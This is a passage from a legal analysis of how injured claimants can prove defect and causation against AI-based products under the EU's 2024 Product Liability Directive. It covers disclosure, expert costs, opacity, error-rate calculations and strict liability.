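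The preamble addresses excessive disclosure more directly. The evidence that a defendant may have to disclose, it explains, includes new documents that the defendant creates "by compiling or classifying the available evidence". A court could therefore order a table of every occasion on which the same model of robot swerved towards a cyclist, with the date, place and software version. A preamble guides the interpretation of a directive but creates no duties of its own, so much depends on whether national judges are willing to make such orders and whether the claimant's lawyer knows which table to ask for.

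A manufacturer that floods the claimant with data could also weaken its own defence. The excessive-difficulty presumption can apply even after the manufacturer has disclosed evidence, and the preamble lists the complexity of the data a claimant has to analyse among the reasons for finding proof excessively difficult. She has to argue that the difficulty exists, but does not have to prove it or explain the system's particular characteristics. An unreadable mass of sensor data would help her make that argument. She would still need evidence that a defect or causal link is likely.

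Wagner would have deleted this presumption. He asks on what grounds a court could still presume a defect that nobody has established if the product did not malfunction or break any safety rule and the manufacturer disclosed everything. His question is fair if someone competent has searched the files, but much weaker if the claimant found no defect because she could not afford the search.

### Paying before knowing

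Hacker raises the cost of experts at almost every stage of his argument. Under the presumption of causation in the fault proposal, claimants would not have needed an expert to show how a breach affected the output, but they would still have needed one to prove the breach. In the product liability claim, Ms Smith would need an expert to find the imbalance in SmartView's images unless she could rely on an obvious malfunction.

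The claimant must also pay before she knows whether the material is worth examining. Hacker connects this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's paradox: a buyer cannot judge the value of information until she has it, and by then she has acquired it without paying. When Hacker applies the paradox to lawsuits, the difficulty falls on the claimant, who can judge the files only after paying for access or for an expert's analysis.

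Invented figures show how this affects the decision to sue. Say that the cyclist's claim is worth €20,000, an expert charges €15,000, and the manufacturer's legal costs are €10,000. If the expert finds a defect, she wins €20,000 and the manufacturer reimburses the fee. If not, she loses the fee and owes the manufacturer's costs, €25,000 in all. Leaving aside her own lawyer, and writing *p* for her chance of winning, she can expect to gain

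*p* × €20,000 − (1 − *p*) × €25,000,

which is positive only if *p* is above about 56%. Before anyone has read the files, she has little basis for such confidence. With a claim worth €200,000 and the same costs, a chance of just over 11% would be enough.

So the cost of experts is mainly a barrier to modest claims, though a seriously injured person without savings may also be unable to pay the fee up front. The example also qualifies Wagner's argument about abuse. The loser-pays rule discourages people from suing to extract a settlement, but it equally discourages an honest claimant who cannot yet tell how strong her case is. If each side in the example bore its own legal costs, but the claimant could still recover the expert's fee by winning, the first threshold would fall to about 43%.

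Hacker calls for claimants who cannot pay to have better access to litigation funding, in which someone else covers the costs of the case. The directive contains no rule on funding, but it lets others bring claims on behalf of several injured people, including, as Wagner notes, organisations entitled to bring collective actions. Joint claims suit software because one expert's report on the robot's obstacle detection could serve everyone injured by the same version. Ten claimants could split the €15,000 fee and pay €1,500 each. Pooling does not help the first person to be hurt, or someone whose accident depended on unusual circumstances.

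### What the files can prove

A claimant who can pay an expert still needs the right kind of evidence. In *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, Ljupcho Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, looks at disputes over AI, mainly in North America, and asks what evidence the parties and judges needed to argue about causation. He then compares those needs with the two European proposals.

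Expert testimony turns out to be the preferred evidence, which supports Hacker's concern about cost. Grozdanovski finds that experts focus on how a system works, while the parties want to know why they should believe its output is accurate. The European proposals mainly provide evidence of whether the company followed the technical rules, which is a different question. He argues that a fair trial also requires an after-the-fact explanation of how the system reached the harmful output. A rejected loan applicant, for instance, would have to show both that the decision was biased and where the bias came from, such as the original data or something the system learned later.

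The cases do not all transfer easily to European product liability. Two that he discusses, *Loomis* and *Pickett*, are American criminal cases. In *Loomis*, a man in Wisconsin objected to a court's use of a proprietary risk score when sentencing him. In *Pickett*, a defendant in New Jersey sought the source code of the software that had linked him to DNA evidence. Both men needed to challenge an output that the state was using against them. The cyclist instead has to show that the robot was defective. She does not have to discredit the steering command, since everyone can see that it went wrong.

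Evidence about compliance can be very valuable for that purpose. If the files show that the manufacturer broke a safety requirement meant to prevent such collisions, the court must presume a defect, and she may never need to learn why the robot turned. Grozdanovski's criticism is stronger if the files show no breach. She would want someone to replay the scene with different training data or a corrected detector, to see whether the robot still swerved. Article 9 gives her access to evidence the manufacturer already has, and perhaps to a new compilation of it, but its wording does not oblige the manufacturer to run that experiment.

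## How far opacity is the real obstacle

People who call an AI system a "black box" may mean any of three things:

- **Secrecy.** The company holds the training data, logs and test results, and outsiders cannot see them.
- **Complexity.** Only an expert can make sense of the material, and even the expert may be unable to trace how the system reached its output.
- **Uncertainty about the alternative.** Nobody knows what a properly built system would have done in the same situation.

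Hacker calls secrecy "institutional" opacity and complexity "technical" opacity. In his example, software mistakes Ms Smith for a bank robber, and it is uncertain whether software trained on a balanced set of images would have made the same mistake.

A court can overcome secrecy by ordering disclosure, and a well-paid expert can make a complex system easier to understand. But the disclosed files describe the system that was running when the harm occurred, so they may not show what a better one would have done. Courts face similar uncertainty without AI, for example when they ask whether a careful doctor would have saved a patient, but there they can draw on what careful doctors usually notice and do. It is harder to predict how a neural network would have classified one photograph if its developers had trained it on different data.

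### Reasons to think opacity is overstated

Daria Kim of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition objects to the term itself, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* (2023) that words such as "autonomous" and "unexplainable" have misled lawmakers about how much control people have over AI systems. A machine learning system calculates statistical patterns from data, using mathematical functions that people chose, and the relationship between input and output is known and deterministic. In Kim's view, the main difficulty is that many people contribute to the harm. A court that thinks of the system as acting by itself may overlook the human conduct behind the output.

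If the software is deterministic, an expert can reproduce the error by feeding the same photograph into the same version, then change the photograph bit by bit to see when the error disappears. But determinism does not guarantee an explanation. Hacker points out that deterministic systems can also produce outputs that their developers did not foresee.

The Product Liability Directive of 2024 partly solves the problem of many contributors. As adopted, it makes a manufacturer liable for a defective component built into its product, and everyone liable for the same damage can be sued for all of it. A hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage. The injured cyclist can therefore sue the delivery robot's manufacturer without finding out which supplier wrote the faulty code. In a claim based on fault, she would still have to identify whose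 breach led to the collision.

Hacker also cautions against treating all machine learning as complex. Linear regression, one of the simplest methods, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so an expert can see how much each input contributes. AI also doesn't make every part of a claim harder to prove. Hacker says of Ms Smith's losses that connecting an output to the damage is generally no more difficult than with any other machine.

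Other models are much less readable. Hacker wrote in 2023 that for support vector machines, which classify data by drawing boundaries in many dimensions, it was practically impossible to score how much each input mattered across the whole model. A company using such a model cannot provide that explanation, but he argues that it should bear the consequences because it chose the model. That is fair if a readable model would have worked as well, but less fair if it would have made more mistakes and injured more people.

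### Wagner's objection to the excessive-difficulty presumption

When full proof is too hard, the excessive-difficulty presumption lets a claimant succeed by showing that a defect or causal link is likely. The 2022 draft also required her to show that the product "contributed" to the damage. Wagner found this circular because he could not see what "contributed" meant if not "caused", and a claimant who had proved causation would not need a court to presume it.

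The draft was less circular than he thought. A product can cause damage that no defect in it caused. For example, the robot broke the cyclist's leg whether or not anything was wrong with it. Hacker reads the condition this way. The legislators ended the argument by leaving the condition out of Article 10(4) of the adopted directive. They also removed a separate right to "contest" the presumption's requirements, which Wagner had called superfluous and confusing. The preamble still mentions that right, and the general right of rebuttal remains.

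Wagner thought the rule made sense only as a lower standard of proof, with "likely" meaning more likely than not. The preamble, in the text issued by the Council of the EU, now gives a similar explanation: national law often requires "a high degree of probability", which would make the right to compensation ineffective in complex cases, so the claimant should have to show only that the defect or causal link is likely. The preamble also says this avoids reversing the burden of proof. But Article 10(4) still calls the rule a presumption, and the preamble does not define "likely" as a percentage.

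The preamble also makes it easier to argue that proof is excessively difficult. The claimant does not have to describe the AI system's characteristics or say how they make the causal link harder to establish. One of the preamble's examples of complexity is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the system's inner workings.

None of this answers Wagner's main objection, that a court has no grounds to call a defect likely if full disclosure has revealed nothing wrong. One reply is that evidence of a defect may come from outside the manufacturer's files. For example, the robot might hit cyclists at dusk three times as often as competing robots on similar streets. That comparison could persuade a court that the design is probably defective, even if no safety rule sets a maximum collision rate and the files do not settle whether the manufacturer could have built a better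 detector. But if the claimant can point only to an accident and an unreadable model, Wagner is right, because not knowing how a system works is no evidence that it is defective.

He is especially doubtful about presuming both the defect and the causal link, and a calculation with invented figures supports him. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the robot was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the collision. Both the defect and the causal link, given a defect, are more likely than not, but the chance that a defect caused the collision is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. A court that considers the two questions separately could hold the manufacturer liable for an accident that a defect probably did not cause.

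### What full access would leave unproved

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest case that opacity is a serious obstacle. The researchers, from the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, were not stating the Commission's official position. They wrote three hypothetical accidents and asked what an expert could prove with access to the documentation, data and logs.

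The researchers chose systems that were close to the market and worked without human control. The victims could have no contract with the company, and the researchers avoided accidents that insurance would cover, which ruled out self-driving cars. The harm had to be personal injury or property damage, so they used mobile robots in places open to others. A team that included lawyers, engineers and social scientists worked out the details. Because the team selected cases to illustrate the difficulties, the study cannot show how common those difficulties are.

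A robot cleaning a pedestrian street hits a colourful baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern, and the baby is slightly injured. The camera software may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner, perhaps because an update had made it ignore uncertain detections. Vandals might also have put stickers on the banner to confuse the software, or someone might have hacked the robot.

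An expert might find that the stroller was missing from the robot's list of detected objects, and that the raw sensor data looked normal, which would make jamming less likely. But Fernández Llorca and colleagues think this would show only a correlation between the missed detection and the collision. The stroller might have rolled into the robot because nobody had put the brake on. The company might also show that the same robot would have stopped in slightly different light.

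Under the adopted directive, the baby's family may not need to settle all of this. Driving into a parked stroller could count as an obvious malfunction, and the court would then presume a defect without knowing whether it came from the update. Whether the stroller rolled is an ordinary question about an accident that video might answer. Evidence that the robot detects strollers only in good light could hurt the manufacturer more than it helps.

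A child runs towards a delivery drone as it lands in a suburban area. The drone fails to abort the landing, seriously injures the child and crashes into a parked car. The expert's chances of finding out why depend on how the manufacturer built the system. If separate modules detect obstacles, plan the route and control the rotors, the expert can check whether the child appears on the obstacle list. If so, the expert can examine the planned route and rotor speeds to see why the drone kept descending. Fernández Llorca and colleagues accept that such records could be evidence of a defect and of its link to the injury.

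In an end-to-end system, one network turns raw sensor data directly into rotor commands, so there may be no obstacle list to inspect. The expert could find correlations between possible causes and the crash but might be unable to establish which one caused it. A manufacturer's design choices can therefore make causation easier or harder to prove later.

A school robot about 1.3 metres tall helps autistic children practise social skills and adapts to each child. In one version of the case, it fails to detect a child with darker skin and hits them. In another, it hits an autistic child who behaves unexpectedly. In the third, a child without autism plays with it regularly, comes to prefer it to people and develops a psychological disorder.

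The last version is a difficult case for Hacker's view that AI does not complicate the link between output and damage. The harm builds up over many conversations rather than coming from any single output, and meanwhile the robot changes in response to the child. Family or school problems might explain the disorder just as well. Lawyers face similar problems with medicines that have slow side effects, but every patient gets the same pill, whereas this robot behaves differently with each child.

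### What error rates can prove

Uncertainty about what would have happened without the defect can decide a case even when the claimant has every file and a good expert. Suppose the ordeal left Ms Smith with a medically recognised psychological injury, so that the directive covers her claim against SmartView, the software's developer. She has proved that the shortage of women in the training images made the software defective, and must still show that the defect caused the false match. The rates below are invented.

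| Women wrongly identified by the flawed system | Women wrongly identified by a sound system | Share of the flawed system's errors due to the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | (5 − 2) / 5 = 60% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | (3 − 2) / 3 = 33% |

The calculation assumes that the flawed system makes every error that a sound one would make. So in the first row, the two women the sound system misidentifies are among the five the flawed system misidentifies, and the flaw accounts for the other three. If nothing distinguishes Ms Smith from the other four women, there is a 60% chance that she is one of those three.

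If "likely" means more likely than not, she succeeds at 60% and fails at 33%. Under a national standard that requires, say, 90% certainty, she fails in both cases, even though the flaw probably caused her injury in the first case. In general, the share is 1 − *s*/*f*, where *f* is the flawed system's error rate and *s* is the sound system's. The share exceeds 50% only if the flawed system makes more than twice as many errors as the sound one, and it reaches 90% only if the flawed system makes at least ten times as many.

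A lower standard helps claimants, but it also compensates some people whom the flaw did not harm. If the software checks a million women at the rates in the first row, it misidentifies 500. All of them could win if they met the directive's other conditions, including the 200 whom a sound system would also have misidentified. At the rates in the second row, it misidentifies 300, and none can win on these rates alone, although the flaw harmed 100 of them.

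The assumption behind the calculation may well be wrong, because a system trained on different images may confuse different faces. If the sound system makes errors only on women whom the flawed system gets right, the flaw accounts for all of the flawed system's errors. The 60% and 33% are therefore minimums. If the two systems in the second row share only one error, the flaw accounts for two of the flawed system's three errors, or 67%, and Ms Smith passes the "likely" test after all.

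An expert could find out more about Ms Smith's own case by retraining SmartView's software on a balanced set of images and showing it the same security footage. Training usually involves some randomness, so one new version would prove little. If the expert trained twenty and only four of them picked out Ms Smith, that would be good evidence that the skewed data caused the original software to pick her out.

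### Whether a clearer view of the model would help

Interpretability research, which studies how AI models work internally, might make causation easier to prove. But Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) wrote in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that even the best methods of the time often gave wrong, misleading or incomplete explanations. They also found it unclear how anyone could prove convincingly that a fault in a generative AI system had caused a harmful output. The field has moved quickly since, so their judgment of its tools may be out of date.

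Even a perfect tool would show how the existing model made the error, but not whether better training data would have prevented it. Suppose the tool shows that the software matched Ms Smith to the robber mainly by her hairline, and the match disappears when an expert switches off the part of the network that responds to hairlines. This makes Ms Smith's case more plausible, since a model trained on few images of women may not have learned better ways to tell them apart. But software trained on a balanced set might have relied on hairlines too. To rule that out, the expert needs to compare the model with others trained on better data.

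Interpretability could help more if the defect lies in the model itself. If an expert can show that the robot's detector fails to detect anyone partly hidden by a parked car, and that this is why it missed the cyclist, the court may not need to know what went wrong when the manufacturer trained the model.

### What should count as a rebuttal

Ms Smith may not have to prove a percentage. Once she has established the defect, Article 10(3) presumes causation if her damage is of a kind typical of that defect. Hacker suggests that damage is typical if the defect may lead to it in the ordinary course of events. On that reading, she benefits from the presumption even at 33%, because software trained on too few women can be expected to confuse women with one another.

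SmartView would then have to rebut the presumption. Hacker would not let it do so merely by pointing out that a sound system might have made the same error. A defendant could make that argument even if a sound system erred only once in ten million cases.

His argument holds if the same error was merely possible, but it does not settle what happens if the error was probable. At the rates in the second row, SmartView could say that up to 67% of its false matches would have happened anyway. The directive does not specify how sure a court must be before it accepts a rebuttal. Even if 51% were enough, these rates would not prove SmartView's point, because 67% is a maximum and the true share could be much lower. SmartView would have a real rebuttal if it retrained the software on balanced data and nineteen of twenty versions still named Ms Smith. It makes practical sense to place this burden on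 SmartView, which already has the software, data and staff to run the test.

### Opacity as a ground for strict liability

Strict liability would avoid the comparison, because the claimant would not have to show that a better system would have spared her. Cvetković (2025), in *Black Box as a Justification for Strict Liability for AI-Related Damage*, examines this option in Serbia, which is outside the EU. Serbian law already imposes strict liability for dangerous objects and activities, and the defendant has to disprove causation. Judges decide what counts as dangerous, which can include explosives, lifts and even a badly placed ladder, so they could add AI without new legislation.

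Cvetković distinguishes "strong" black boxes, which nobody can understand or predict, from "weak" ones, which experts can partly reverse-engineer. The case for strict liability is that negligence is often impractical to prove when a system is opaque, and that developers who pay for the harm have a reason to test more carefully. The main arguments against it are that it could drive small companies out of the market and that developers might take less care if doing so would not protect them from liability.

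Opacity by itself is a weak reason for strict liability, because a system can be very dangerous even when its workings are readable, and an opaque system that recommends films is unlikely to injure anyone. Cvetković acknowledges that the arguments for strict liability for AI largely overlap with those for other dangerous things. That suggests the case for strict liability rests mainly on danger, as it does for explosives.

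He also raises a principle of "AI neutrality", under which strict liability should not apply to a system that is consistently safer than the alternative. On this view, an injured person should not be better off merely because an AI system caused the harm. The principle is a good objection to strict liability for a delivery robot that has fewer accidents than human couriers, but a weaker objection to a presumption of causation, because the robot's safety record does not help the cyclist prove what went wrong in her own accident.
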